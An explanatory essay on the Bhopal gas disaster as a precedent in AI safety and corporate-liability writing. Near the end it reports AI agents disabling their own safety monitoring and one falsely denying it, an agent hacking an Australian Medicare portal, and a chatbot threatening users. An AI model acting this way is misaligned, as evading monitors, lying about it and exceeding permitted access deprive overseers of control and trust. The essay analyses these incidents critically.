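# The Bhopal disaster as a precedent in writing on AI safety and corporate liability

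## What happened at Bhopal and where AI writing mentions it

On the night of 2–3 December 1984, toxic gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, the capital of Madhya Pradesh in central India. The gas killed thousands of people within days and injured hundreds of thousands, and many regard the leak as the worst industrial accident in history. An American company, Union Carbide Corporation ("Union Carbide"), owned just over half of the Indian firm that ran the plant. In 1989, Union Carbide settled with the Indian government for $470 million, a sum that survivors' groups have contested ever since. Some writers on AI risk now cite the case as a warning about AI companies.

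### The plant and the night of the leak

Union Carbide's subsidiary, Union Carbide India Limited, ran the plant, which dated from 1969 and supplied pesticides for India's drive to grow more food. Eckerman and Børsen (2018), in *Corporate and Governmental Responsibilities for Preventing Chemical Disasters*, report that Union Carbide owned 50.9% of the subsidiary. Indian investors, including the national government and banks it controlled, held the rest. From 1980 the plant made its own methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic liquid used to produce the pesticide Sevin. MIC boils at 39°C, its vapour is heavier than air, and it reacts with water, releasing a great deal of heat.

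The state government had set aside a zone outside the town for dangerous industries, but made an exception and let the subsidiary build the MIC unit on its existing site, near the railway station in the Old Town. Poor settlements stood against the factory. Ayres and Rohatgi (1987), in *Bhopal*, note that most of the squatters had arrived after the plant did, looking for work and water, and that the state's chief minister gave them legal title only in May 1984.

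Ayres and Rohatgi also reconstruct the night hour by hour. At about 10:30 p.m. a worker began flushing pipes that connected to the MIC storage tanks. Nobody had inserted the slip blind, a metal plate that seals off the section being washed, and several valves were open or defective. Water probably ran through them into Tank 610, which held 40 to 50 tonnes of MIC. The water reacted with the MIC and heated the tank. The heat made MIC molecules link together into solid polymer, and this released more heat, which boiled off the remaining liquid. At 11 p.m. the pressure gauge showed 10 pounds per square inch, above the recommended 2 to 3, and the staff assumed that the gauge was faulty. By 12:40 a.m. the pressure was approaching 40. Minutes later the concrete around the tank cracked and gas shot out of a vent stack 33 metres high. The equipment meant to cool the tank and to neutralise or burn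 escaping gas was out of service. The staff sounded the public siren at 12:50, switched it off after five minutes, as company procedure required, and did not sound it continuously again until 2 a.m. or later.

Union Carbide maintains that a disgruntled worker put the water directly into the tank. Eckerman and Børsen find the pipe-washing account more convincing, but they argue that either way, the scale of the disaster depended on the plant's design and location and the lack of any emergency plan for the neighbours.

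Published figures for the amount of gas disagree too, probably because of confusion over units. Amnesty International's *Bhopal* (2024) gives about 27 metric tonnes of MIC, while Amnesty International's *India* (2024), a statement from later the same year, gives about 40. Amnesty International's *Clouds of injustice* (2004) quotes Union Carbide's own estimate of 54,000 pounds of MIC plus 26,000 pounds of reaction products. That is 27 American short tons of MIC, or 40 short tons with the reaction products included.

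### Counting the dead and injured

Estimates of the death toll run from about 1,750 to more than 22,000. The figure in Indian legal proceedings is 5,295. Janata Weekly's *Why Victims of the 1984 Bhopal Gas Tragedy are Yet to Find Closure* reports that claims courts accepted that many death claims from more than a million applications between 1992 and 2004. Other sources counted different things over different periods.

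| Deaths | Period | Source and method |
|---|---|---|
| 1,750 to 2,500 | Immediate aftermath | Ayres and Rohatgi; no method given, and they note that nobody could systematically count deaths among people who fled |
| 3,928 | To 1991 | Official figure, as Eckerman and Børsen report it |
| 5,295 | Claims decided by 2004 | Claims courts, as Janata Weekly reports |
| 7,000 to 10,000 | First three days | Amnesty International, 2004; testimony about burials, cremations and shrouds |
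| At least 8,000 | First days | Eckerman and Børsen, from Eckerman's earlier book |
| 15,248 | To October 2003 | State relief department, quoted by Amnesty International in 2004 |
| More than 22,000 | To 2024 | Amnesty International, 2024; immediate and later deaths together |

Amnesty International based its estimate of deaths over three days on accounts from people who had handled the bodies. A municipal truck driver said that he and his colleagues moved at least 1,600 bodies on 3 December alone. The man who supplied wood to one cremation ground said that more than 7,000 bodies were taken there, and the cloth merchants' association said it had provided shrouds for at least 10,000 Hindu victims. These are round numbers recalled long afterwards, but they come from people in separate trades and all suggest a total well above the official count.

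The researchers estimated later deaths by comparing mortality in the affected districts with mortality in control groups, and found at least 15,000 between 1985 and 2003. The only systematic mortality study stopped in 1993, so they presumably extrapolated the last ten years. Adding 15,000 to the lower three-day figure gives 22,000, which appears to be the source of the number now cited.

The claims courts were bound to count fewer deaths. In many cases nobody in the family was left to file a claim. Others died after leaving the city, and there are reports that the authorities dumped bodies in the Narmada river without registering them. Families filed some 15,000 death claims, and the government accepted just over 5,000. It is reasonable to treat 5,295 as close to a minimum, and 22,000 as an estimate, most of which comes from a statistical comparison.

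Injury figures also vary by source. Business Standard, covering a Supreme Court hearing in 2023, gave 568,292 injured. Janata Weekly's figure of more than 573,000 comes from adding the dead to that number. According to Organiser's *Bhopal gas tragedy: Supreme Court dismissed Govt of India's petition* (2023), the Indian government's plea to the court gave 527,894, compared with an earlier assumption of 70,000. Totals this large include injuries of every degree, many of them minor. Eckerman and Børsen put the number of people with possible permanent injuries at 100,000 to 200,000, whereas Amnesty International's 2024 report gives a figure of more than half a million with some degree of permanent injury.

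### Bhopal in writing on AI

Writers on AI have used the Bhopal disaster to make three arguments. The first is that commercial competition erodes safety until a known hazard becomes a disaster. The second is that people far from a company, with no say in its decisions, bear the risks it takes. The third is that compensation under liability law is too small and comes too late to make a dangerous company careful. All three are relevant to frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models.

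In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) come closest to the argument about eroded safety. The title adapts that of Ralph Nader's 1965 book on car safety, and "AUC" is a common score for how well a model sorts cases into classes. They argue that a component's good score does not make the surrounding system of people, machines and incentives safe. Their abstract lists the catastrophes at Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima-Daiichi and Bhopal, and the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. They reject the idea that such events are freak accidents, because the hazards were "well-known beforehand but not acted upon".

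The paper does not mention Bhopal or Fukushima after the abstract, so it offers no evidence for its claim about Bhopal. The body sets out six "unlearned lessons" and illustrates them with other cases. *Challenger* and Three Mile Island illustrate poor perception of risk, and the Boeing 737 MAX illustrates bad incentives. Chernobyl illustrates three of the six lessons, including the one about permanent rush, for which the paper also cites the loss of an American submarine. The collapse of Silicon Valley Bank and the conduct of Facebook illustrate what happens when staff cannot deliver bad news. The paper mentions the chemical industry once, in passing, as a business that came to see its survival as tied to safety, but names no accident there.

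Other sources partly support the claim. Union Carbide's manuals warned that water in an MIC tank could start a reaction that began slowly and then turned violent. A confidential company audit in May 1982 listed 61 hazards, 30 of them major, although the auditors said they had found nothing requiring immediate correction. Ayres and Rohatgi accept that every element of the accident, from leaking valves to skipped procedures, had occurred at the plant before, but they conclude that nobody, including designers, managers and public officials, had anticipated a release on this scale. People knew about the individual hazards but failed to imagine them occurring together. Kroll and colleagues' lesson on risk perception, which covers ignored interactions and limited imagination, fits Bhopal better than the sentence in their abstract does.

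The idea of safety culture links this accident research to AI companies. A safety culture is the shared habits and priorities that determine whether an organisation acts on known hazards. Kroll and colleagues use the term broadly and warn against treating a culture as something managers can install, like an operating system. A good culture may allow a junior worker to raise an alarm or overrule a superior, but they argue that the alarm changes the outcome only if the organisation has agreed in advance to treat such a concern as decisive.

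The night at Bhopal could have served as an example of a worker who was free to report a problem but whose report made no difference. At 11:45 p.m., about an hour before the gas burst out, a worker, V. N. Singh, reported a leak to the MIC supervisor, who decided to deal with it after the next tea break. The supervisor later said he had understood it to be a water leak. Small MIC leaks were common at the plant, and the staff did not necessarily think them significant.

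*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar argument at greater length but never mentions Bhopal. "Normalization of deviance" is the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for the way an organisation comes to accept breaches of its own safety norms because no disaster has yet followed. The paper draws on three cases. At NASA, schedule pressure and a run of successful flights shifted the burden of proof onto the engineers who wanted to delay *Challenger*. At Three Mile Island, the people who could have acted on small faults never learned of them. Boeing's own employees did much of the certification work on the 737 MAX that the regulator nominally oversaw.

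Barkett and colleagues find counterparts to all of this among frontier AI developers, which compete to release models, take uneventful releases as evidence of safety, and write and enforce their own safety policies. They acknowledge that their cases show how drift works but not how often it ends in disaster, and that the signs they see in AI companies are also consistent with organisations learning under difficult conditions. An argument from Bhopal would face the same objections.

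AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) lists events that activists used to press for regulation of a technology, as a guide to how AI policy might develop. The list includes three nuclear accidents, the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, the ozone hole, mad cow disease and several medical scandals, but no accident at a chemical plant. Bhopal seems to qualify, since it led India to pass new safety laws, though Eckerman and Børsen say that few of them have been put into practice. The omission may mean little, because AI Impacts offers the list only as "some examples" and warns that it did not research all of them thoroughly.

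These works are too few to show how often AI writers cite Bhopal. They favour examples from nuclear power and, in two of the three, aerospace. Only Barkett and colleagues explain their choice, saying they picked cases "for their records" because each is among the most exhaustively investigated failures of the past half-century. Eckerman and Børsen call Bhopal one of the most publicly scrutinised disasters, and a single book on it cites some 200 sources, but there is no agreed account of it. Presidential commissions reported on *Challenger* and Three Mile Island, and a congressional committee investigated the 737 MAX, whereas the main reports on Bhopal came from Union Carbide, Indian government scientists, trade unions and campaigners, who still dispute how the water got in. The 1989 settlement ended the civil case before any court had decided who was liable.

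Any further explanation is inference. AI writers take much of their theory from scholars who worked on nuclear and aerospace accidents, and they probably take their examples from the same scholars. Vaughan studied *Challenger*, and Charles Perrow, whose idea of the "normal accident" both papers use, wrote about Three Mile Island and published his main book in 1984, the year of the leak. American readers also know these accidents better, although that does not explain why Chernobyl is prominent.

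Blame may also make Bhopal harder to use as an example in AI writing. Barkett and colleagues describe competent people who follow procedure and drift into failure without any villain, but Bhopal is remembered as having one. Amnesty International, for example, calls it a corporate crime. This doesn't rule out the comparison, since Ayres and Rohatgi thought it quite possible that most of the failures at the plant had innocent explanations.

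Bhopal also differs from *Challenger* and Three Mile Island in the kind of harm it caused. *Challenger* killed its own crew, and AI Impacts rates the harm from Three Mile Island as too small to measure. Those two cases help a writer explain how people inside an organisation misjudge danger. Bhopal is more useful for writing about neighbours who never agreed to the risk, or about the compensation they received.

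## Whether commercial pressure eroded safety at Bhopal, and whether it does so in AI companies

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, cite Bhopal as an example of what competition does to safety. All three worked at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. Their argument has four steps:

1. Companies that face strong competition favour short-term profit over safety.
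2. This has already contributed to disasters, including the Ford Pinto, the Boeing 737 MAX and Bhopal.
3. AI companies compete in the same way, so a careful company that slows down gives its less careful rivals an advantage.
4. AI companies are therefore likely to release unsafe systems, and may build very powerful AI before anyone knows how to make it safe.

The Pinto and the 737 MAX are cases of haste. Ford faced growing competition from imported cars, planned the Pinto in only 25 months, and placed the fuel tank where a rear collision could make it explode. Boeing wanted a more fuel-efficient aircraft quickly to compete with Airbus. It added a new flight-control system with too little testing and pilot training, and two crashes killed 346 people. On Bhopal, Hendrycks and colleagues write that the company neglected maintenance and training to save money as profits fell, and that this is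 "often considered a consequence of competitive pressures".

"An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks" discusses Bhopal in its section on the AI race but not in its section on organisational risk. The latter uses accidents that happened without much competition, such as *Challenger*, Chernobyl and the 1979 escape of anthrax from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. It attributes the anthrax release partly to poor maintenance at a state-run site, so neglected maintenance doesn't by itself show that competition was the cause. Bhopal supports the argument that competition erodes safety only if competition left the plant short of money and that shortage caused the neglect.

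### The cuts and the failed safeguards

There is good evidence that cost-cutting caused much of the neglect at Bhopal. *Impressions of Bhopal* (Macleod, 2014), written by a chemical engineer, describes a series of savings that ended in a 1983 programme of "savage cuts in staffing, maintenance and training". *Remembering Bhopal 40 years on* (2024), a special issue of the engineering journal *Loss Prevention Bulletin* to which Macleod also contributed, describes how some maintenance workers lost their jobs and other experienced staff left to find new ones. Managers replaced them with operators who lacked full training in the MIC section, and by the night of the leak no maintenance crew was on shift.

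Nearly every safeguard failed that night, though not always because of the cuts.

| Safeguard | State on the night | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|
| Refrigeration of the MIC tanks | Off since June 1984 | Saving money |
| Temperature alarm | Permanently in alarm, so of no use as a warning | Loss of refrigeration |
| Scrubber, to neutralise gas with caustic soda | Idle, and too small for so large a release | Maintenance shutdown; design |
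| Flare tower, to burn off gas | Cut off from the scrubber | Nobody had replaced a corroded pipe |
| Water curtain, to knock down escaping gas | Reached 12 to 15 metres, while the gas came out at 33 metres | Design |
| Spare tank, to take MIC from a tank in trouble | Nobody opened the connecting valve | Faulty gauge that showed the tank as partly full |
| Limit on filling the tank to half | Tank 610 more than 80% full | Operating decision |

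Shutting off the refrigeration is the clearest case of a saving that made the plant more dangerous. Union Carbide's manual called for a temperature near 0°C and never above 15°C. With the cooling off, apparently to save electricity, the tanks normally stood at about 20°C. According to Ayres and Rohatgi, one of the reactions that turn MIC into a solid runs up to 200 times faster at 25°C than at 0°C.

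The water curtain and the scrubber, however, would have been too weak even at a profitable plant. Engineers disagree about the flare. Macleod thinks a working one could have greatly reduced the harm, but Ayres and Rohatgi think lighting it would have set off a violent explosion.

Managers also had plenty of warning. In December 1981 toxic liquid escaped during maintenance and killed a worker, Ashraf Mohammed Khan. In February 1982 a leaking pump seal put sixteen people in hospital, and that October a pipe leak injured or exposed eighteen more. Workers protested about safety, and their three most active union leaders lost their jobs that year.

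The company auditors who visited in May 1982 found staff cleaning filters without slip blinds, which were also missing on the night of the leak. They also found valves that leaked badly. A year later the Indian subsidiary said it had fixed the problems or was fixing them. Ayres and Rohatgi consider a similar assurance from the works manager "much too optimistic".

These accidents and the audit came before the 1983 programme. The cuts made things worse at a plant that already had serious safety problems, including a water curtain and scrubber that were weak from the start.

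### How the water got in

Union Carbide blames the disaster on a saboteur. The Los Angeles Times' *Carbide's Sabotage Theory at Bhopal Angers Indians* reported that Warren Anderson, the company's chairman, told employees in late 1985 that a deliberate act was the only plausible explanation. The company calculated that the reaction needed 120 to 240 gallons of water, and its executives said that so much could only have entered a sealed tank if someone had put it there deliberately.

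The company's consultants later made the case in more detail. Kalelkar (1988), in *Investigation of Large-Magnitude Incidents*, concluded with "virtual certainty" that someone had connected a hose directly to Tank 610. The consultants pointed to a missing pressure gauge, a hose left running and signs that staff had altered the log sheets. The rival theory, that water came from the pipe-washing, also has difficulties. The water would have had to rise seven metres and travel about 150 metres, past valves that were supposedly closed. When investigators drilled into the pipe at its lowest point two months after the disaster, they found no water.

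Macleod answers that nobody knows which valves were open, and that the runaway reaction could have blown the pipe clear. Srinivas Varadarajan, who led the Indian government's scientific investigation, said that a little water and a trace of iron would have been enough. He also asked why a saboteur would know more about the danger of water than the company's own engineers, since the safety manuals found at the plant contained no warning about it. This point is weaker because other Union Carbide manuals did. Everyone on shift that night has disputed the sabotage story.

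The reliability engineer Kenneth Bloch proposed another explanation in a 2016 book, *Rethinking Bhopal*. Loss Prevention Bulletin sets it out step by step:

- The pumps that moved MIC out of the tanks leaked dangerously, so the staff began pushing it out with nitrogen pressure instead.
- This used nitrogen that was meant to keep air and moisture out of the vent pipes, and the pipes rusted.
- The rust helped MIC turn into solid deposits, which stopped the valves from closing properly.
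- In the last days before the leak, Tank 610 would not hold pressure, so the operators could not empty it.
- They probably tried to wash the deposits out of a valve just above the tank, relying on one other valve to keep the water out. That valve was leaking too, and only a plug of solid MIC was blocking it. The water dissolved the plug and ran into the tank.

Bloch's theory explains the hose and the missing gauge without a saboteur, because operators at the plant habitually removed a gauge and attached a hose to the opening. It also links the accident to cost-cutting, since proper washing required a maintenance crew to insert a barrier and the shift no longer had one. But it is a reconstruction made three decades later. The state government dissolved its judicial inquiry in December 1985, and no independent investigation replaced it.

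The dispute over sabotage matters less to the argument about competition than it may seem. A saboteur could have let the water in, but sabotage would not explain why the refrigeration had been off for months or why the flare was missing a pipe.

### A plant in decline

The evidence that competition caused the lack of money is weaker. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Broughton's *The Bhopal disaster and its aftermath* (2005), a review in a public health journal, but Broughton links competition to an earlier decision. The plant at first made pesticide from imported ingredients. Pressure from competitors then led the Indian subsidiary to make the ingredients itself, a more hazardous process.

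Broughton explains the later losses differently. Crop failures and famine had left Indian farmers in debt, with less to spend on pesticide. By 1984 the plant was running at a quarter of its capacity, though Ayres and Rohatgi put the figure at barely half. It was also oversized, unreliable and expensive to run. In July 1984 the local managers were told to close it and prepare it for sale. When no buyer appeared, the company planned to shut it for good by 31 December.

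So competition helped bring MIC production to Bhopal, and a fall in demand later left the plant short of money. A defender of the original argument could reply that with fewer rivals, the company would have made bigger profits and could have afforded to run a loss-making plant properly. That may be true, but it makes competition only one cause among several. Other companies made safer choices, though they presumably had competitors too. *The export of hazardous industries in 2015* notes that large German and Japanese chemical companies would not store MIC in large tanks at all.

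The pressure at Bhopal also differed from that behind the Pinto and the 737 MAX. Ford and Boeing were hurrying to sell new products, whereas the managers at Bhopal had a deadline to use up the remaining MIC before the plant closed. Civil unrest after the assassination of Prime Minister Indira Gandhi on 31 October had held up this work for most of November, and the operators were still trying to empty Tank 610 the day before the leak.

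A race to release a new AI model therefore looks more like the Pinto case than Bhopal. The closest match to Bhopal would be a developer that is losing money and cutting its safety staff, or an older system that is still in use but that its owner no longer wants to pay to maintain.

Bhopal may also show how commercial pressure travels through a company. Ayres and Rohatgi think it virtually certain that Union Carbide pushed the subsidiary to reduce the plant's losses, but doubt that top managers specified how. Executives can set a financial target and leave people further down to find the savings. Executives at an AI company could similarly set a release date that leads staff to skip tests, without ever telling them to.

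### Whether AI companies behave this way

Hendrycks and colleagues cite the launch of Microsoft's AI search engine in February 2023 as evidence for their claim about AI. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said a race was starting and the company would move fast. Another executive wrote in an internal email that it would be an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. Within weeks the chatbot had threatened users. This is good evidence of haste, although it concerns one product at one company and the harm was slight compared with Bhopal.

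*OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports two more recent incidents in which OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied having done so. This case looks closer to Bhopal because, as there, a safeguard was not fully working when people might have needed it. But nobody at OpenAI had turned it off to save money. OpenAI said that the behaviour could be harmless over-persistence and that it had no satisfying explanation. The incidents would support the argument about competition only if OpenAI gave the agents too much freedom because it was in a hurry.

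There is also evidence that AI companies can slow down. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI described pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. Later in November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay.

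Read strictly, the argument implies that neither company would have paused while its rivals carried on. But the delays were short. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. A company that accepts such a short delay might not accept one long enough for a rival to overtake it. Both companies were also leading their field when they paused, so their behaviour is weak evidence of what a struggling developer would do.

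### The chemical industry's voluntary code

Hendrycks and colleagues recommend safety regulation that applies to every developer, so that none gains by neglecting safety. After Bhopal, the chemical industry tried to write common rules for itself through its Responsible Care programme. It began in Canada, where the industry association made it compulsory for members after the disaster, and the American association adopted it in the late 1980s. Union Carbide was among the large companies that promoted it.

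The companies had practical reasons to act together. Von Knebel, in *Responsible Care & Security Code (ACC)*, reports that the share of people with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. Dow Canada found that people within six kilometres of its plants judged the company itself, while people further away judged it by the reputation of the whole industry. An accident at a careless company could therefore hurt a careful one. The companies also hoped to prevent stricter laws. Gunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, argues that large chemical companies had an interest in making the scheme work, but that the demand for short-term profit was the greatest obstacle.

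Members signed a set of principles and adopted codes of practice for areas such as emergency planning and waste. Each year they rated their own progress on a six-point scale, from "no action" to "reassessing management practices". The association encouraged them to go at their own pace, and at first no outsider checked the ratings. In theory it could expel a company that persistently broke the rules, but by the early 2000s it had not expelled any for this.

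Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with non-members and found that members were improving their relative environmental performance more slowly. A second study that von Knebel cites compared members' plants with statistically similar plants owned by non-members. It found that membership raised toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% on average, while pollution across all the plants in the sample was falling by about 4% a year.

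It isn't clear why this happened, but companies with poor records may have had the most to gain from joining, since membership improved their image and required little of them. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. These studies measured pollution, though, and a plant can reduce its everyday emissions without reducing its risk of a disaster, or the other way round. Von Knebel calls the evidence on safety mixed, and thinks the programme did some good by spreading technical knowledge from large companies to small ones and changing attitudes within the industry.

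The American association began requiring outside audits in 2003, nearly two decades after Bhopal. Companies had two years to obtain certification or risk losing their membership. But they could choose their own auditors, which limited public trust in the results, and a 2019 study found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. Another study found that government inspectors visited members less often and were possibly more lenient with them, so members may have received an unintended reward.

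### Lessons for AI standards

von Knebel wrote the case study for a project in which Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, collected examples of industry standards that might be useful for AI. One lesson is that standards need regular revision. An official of the American association admitted that it had let Responsible Care "go stale" in the late 1990s, and AI changes much faster than chemical manufacturing. Another is that AI standards could concentrate on the few most influential developers, whereas Responsible Care had to win over companies of every size. von Knebel also suggests that an especially responsible AI company should lead the effort, and that liability for harm might be a strong incentive to take part.

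The most debatable lesson concerns how strict the rules should be at first, since strict rules may put companies off joining and weak ones may give the public a false sense of security. von Knebel is somewhat hopeful because Responsible Care began with weak rules and tightened them later. The industry's security code, added after the attacks of 11 September 2001, became a model for federal regulation of chemical plants. But the tightening was slow, and a similar delay would be far more serious in AI, where developers replace their best models within months.

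The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, like Responsible Care. The law firm Arnold & Porter explains in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026) that companies signed it with President Trump on 29 September 2026 and that the administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. The accord moves to outside checks much sooner than the chemical industry did. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. The minimum standards for their internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies may have to choose their auditors before they know what standards those auditors will apply.

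## Harm to people far from the company that caused it

*The Fragile Trust We Place In AI Safety*, an opinion essay by Jibu Elias for the Indian broadcaster NDTV, begins and ends with Bhopal. Elias, an AI ethicist who leads a Mozilla Foundation computing programme in India, blames the disaster on ignored warnings and on a company that put profit before accountability. Elias then asks whether AI is heading for another preventable crisis in which "ordinary people bear the cost of corporate choices".

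The AI harms Elias lists are much smaller. American police wrongly arrested three men, Robert Williams, Michael Oliver and Nijeer Parks, after facial recognition software misidentified them. Parks spent ten days in jail and Oliver lost his job. Lending algorithms have reproduced racial and gender biases. Whisper, OpenAI's transcription tool, sometimes invents words that nobody spoke, which could be dangerous in medicine or law.

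The arrests took place in the United States, where OpenAI and most of its main rivals are also based, so the people arrested were geographically close to the AI industry. But they had no say in how companies built the software or how the police used it. Elias wants independent regulators and audits because voluntary "responsible AI" principles leave companies to oversee themselves.

The people of Bhopal were far from Union Carbide in several ways. They were poor and lived on another continent, and a separate company ran the plant. They did not know what the plant's tanks held, and an American court declined to hear their case. An AI harm may share only one of these features.

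### The neighbours, and the plant in West Virginia

The victims lived beside the plant, far from Union Carbide's executives. Jamie Cassels, a Canadian law professor, notes in *The Uncertain Promise of Law* (1991) that most victims were poor day labourers who did not benefit directly from the plant and could not have prevented the disaster.

Union Carbide's plant in Institute, West Virginia, also stored MIC, which makes it the obvious comparison for judging whether the company accepted dangers in India that it would not have accepted at home. The company denied that it had built Bhopal to a lower standard but insisted that such an accident could not have happened at Institute. Lal (1996), in *Sovereign Immunity*, a review of Cassels's later book on the case, takes this as a way of blaming the Indian workers.

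Lal is openly hostile to the company but gives specific evidence. An internal report from September 1984, three months before the disaster, warned of a possible runaway reaction in the MIC tanks at Institute and said the planned response might come too late to save the tanks. In August 1985, after the company had improved the plant's safety equipment, a leak there injured 100 workers. In April 1986, Union Carbide was fined $1.4 million for breaking safety standards. Lal also recalls that in the 1930s some 700 men died of silicosis, a lung disease caused by rock dust, after working on a Union Carbide tunnel in the United States.

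This evidence undermines the company's claim about Institute, but it also weakens the idea that Union Carbide was careless only abroad. The two plants could still have differed in upkeep, as the switched-off refrigeration and the missing maintenance crew were at Bhopal, and even Lal calls Institute the superior operation. Enforcement probably differed too, since Cassels describes Indian safety agencies as underfunded and understaffed. But the American fine came after both leaks, so it is poor evidence that American inspectors were watching closely beforehand.

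### Parent and subsidiary

Union Carbide's main defence was that it did not own the plant. It described itself as a passive investor that dealt with its Indian subsidiary at arm's length, and pointed out that only Indian citizens were running the plant at the time of the leak. Its lawyers even denied that the law recognised multinational corporations.

Union Carbide was more involved in its Indian subsidiary than a passive investor would be. It held most of the shares and so controlled who sat on the subsidiary's board. A former employee in charge of the Indian operations said he had recommended storing MIC in smaller tanks, and that the parent company overruled him. If so, Union Carbide helped make one of the decisions that made the leak so large. Its auditors had also inspected the plant in 1982, and it had almost certainly pressed the subsidiary to cut its losses. None of this shows that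 anyone in America knew the state of the valves in December 1984.

Justice S. K. Seth of the Madhya Pradesh High Court accepted the argument that Union Carbide had real control over the plant when he considered whether it should pay the victims compensation before the trial. He concluded that if the company had chosen to stay out of safety matters, this was "entirely its choice" and no excuse. But he was ruling on the evidence so far, and the case was settled before a trial could test that evidence.

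Cassels takes seriously the case for treating the parent and its subsidiary as separate companies. Limited liability encourages people to invest in businesses they do not manage, and developing countries want that investment. Some subsidiaries do run themselves, and a parent liable for everything might interfere more than the host country would like. But the people living near the plant never agreed to this arrangement, and unlike a bank making a loan, they could not check the subsidiary's finances or ask for security first. The Indian subsidiary had assets of about $50 million, while the Indian government was claiming $3.3 billion.

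The defence also gives a parent company a reason to know less about safety at its subsidiaries. After the American courts had ruled, a lawyer at the drug company Upjohn advised multinationals to give their subsidiaries "as much autonomy as possible concerning operating matters". A parent could follow this advice by leaving safety to local managers while keeping control of strategy and money. If it supervised safety closely, it would be creating evidence against itself.

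### The American ruling

Victims and their lawyers first tried to sue in the United States, where courts awarded much higher damages. By 1986 there were 145 cases before a federal court in New York, on behalf of about 200,000 people. The Indian government, which had made itself the victims' sole representative by law, argued that its own courts could not handle the cases. Research by the legal scholar Marc Galanter supported this argument. He looked for Indian injury and damage cases over ten years, excluding motor accidents, and found only 52 in the published reports. None concerned an industrial or chemical accident, and the cases had taken nearly thirteen years on average.

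Union Carbide asked the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York to dismiss the claims under *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court turn away a case it has the power to hear if another court is better placed. Judge John Keenan agreed on 12 May 1986, in *In Re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster* (1986), and wrote that keeping the case would be "yet another example of imperialism". Most of the victims, witnesses and documents were in India, and Indian law regulated the plant. Keenan also found that the parent company had had little involvement in the plant just before the disaster.

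He attached three conditions. Union Carbide had to accept the authority of the Indian courts, pay any judgment they reached as long as they met minimal standards of due process, and hand over evidence under the broad American rules. In January 1987 the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit upheld the dismissal in *In re Union Carbide Corp. Gas Plant Disaster at Bhopal, India*. It removed the condition about evidence because India had no matching duty. It also struck the wording about minimal due process, which might have implied too low a standard, and said the company could raise any unfairness in the Indian proceedings if India tried to collect the judgment in America.

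Keenan's practical reasons were strong, since a New York jury would have struggled to work out which valves were open in Bhopal. His other reasons were weaker, including his view that American taxpayers should not have to pay for a trial in which their country had little interest. The Indian legal scholar Upendra Baxi called this "Dow-Jones jurisprudence" and replied that India was suing an American company over its own conduct. Much of the evidence about that conduct was presumably in America.

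While trying to have the case moved to India, Union Carbide praised the Indian courts as innovative and well able to handle it. After the company won the move, it complained that those courts did not observe American standards of due process, and it resisted their orders to pay interim compensation. More than four years after the leak, the case had not even reached the exchange of evidence.

### What residents and doctors knew

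People in Bhopal had little information before the leak and not much more after it. According to Cassels, nobody had told the community what substances the plant used or what harm they could do. Rajkumar Keswani, a local journalist, had been predicting a disaster in print for two years, so anyone who read and believed him knew of the general danger. But it would have been far more useful for residents to know what MIC was and what to do if it escaped.

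Doctors then had to treat thousands of patients without knowing what had poisoned them. Lal reports that when they urgently asked Union Carbide's American headquarters about the gas, headquarters replied that it was "harmless". The company also forbade its employees to speak to the press. The Indian authorities were secretive too. Both sides were preparing for a lawsuit, so they withheld information from each other that could have helped doctors.

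### An AI agent in an Australian health portal

Information also came late in a recent AI incident, though the harm was far smaller. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the incident from emails and text messages that the Australian government released.

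| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent, asked to research medical spending, fails to get non-public data from one Australian agency, then hacks into the Medicare portal |
| 12 August | By this date OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident, after reviewing billions of past runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia, the agency in charge of Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public |
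| 11 September | The agency's staff find the email in a daily check |
| 19 September | The news reaches the prime minister's office |

Australia heard nothing about the breach for 83 days. For about the first 54, OpenAI apparently had not noticed it either. At Bhopal, by contrast, staff knew within minutes that gas was escaping. The next 29 days are harder to excuse, because the company knew and the Australian agency did not. Smalley and Greig (2026), in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization*, report that OpenAI said it had wanted time to investigate and give a full account, but accepted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The Australian government itself caused the last nine days of delay.

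OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent saw patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Other kinds of distance mattered less than at Bhopal. OpenAI was running the agent itself, so it had no subsidiary to blame. Australia is a rich country whose prime minister could complain directly to OpenAI's chief executive. The company also promised to send a senior executive before the Australian parliament. People in Bhopal had no such access to Union Carbide.

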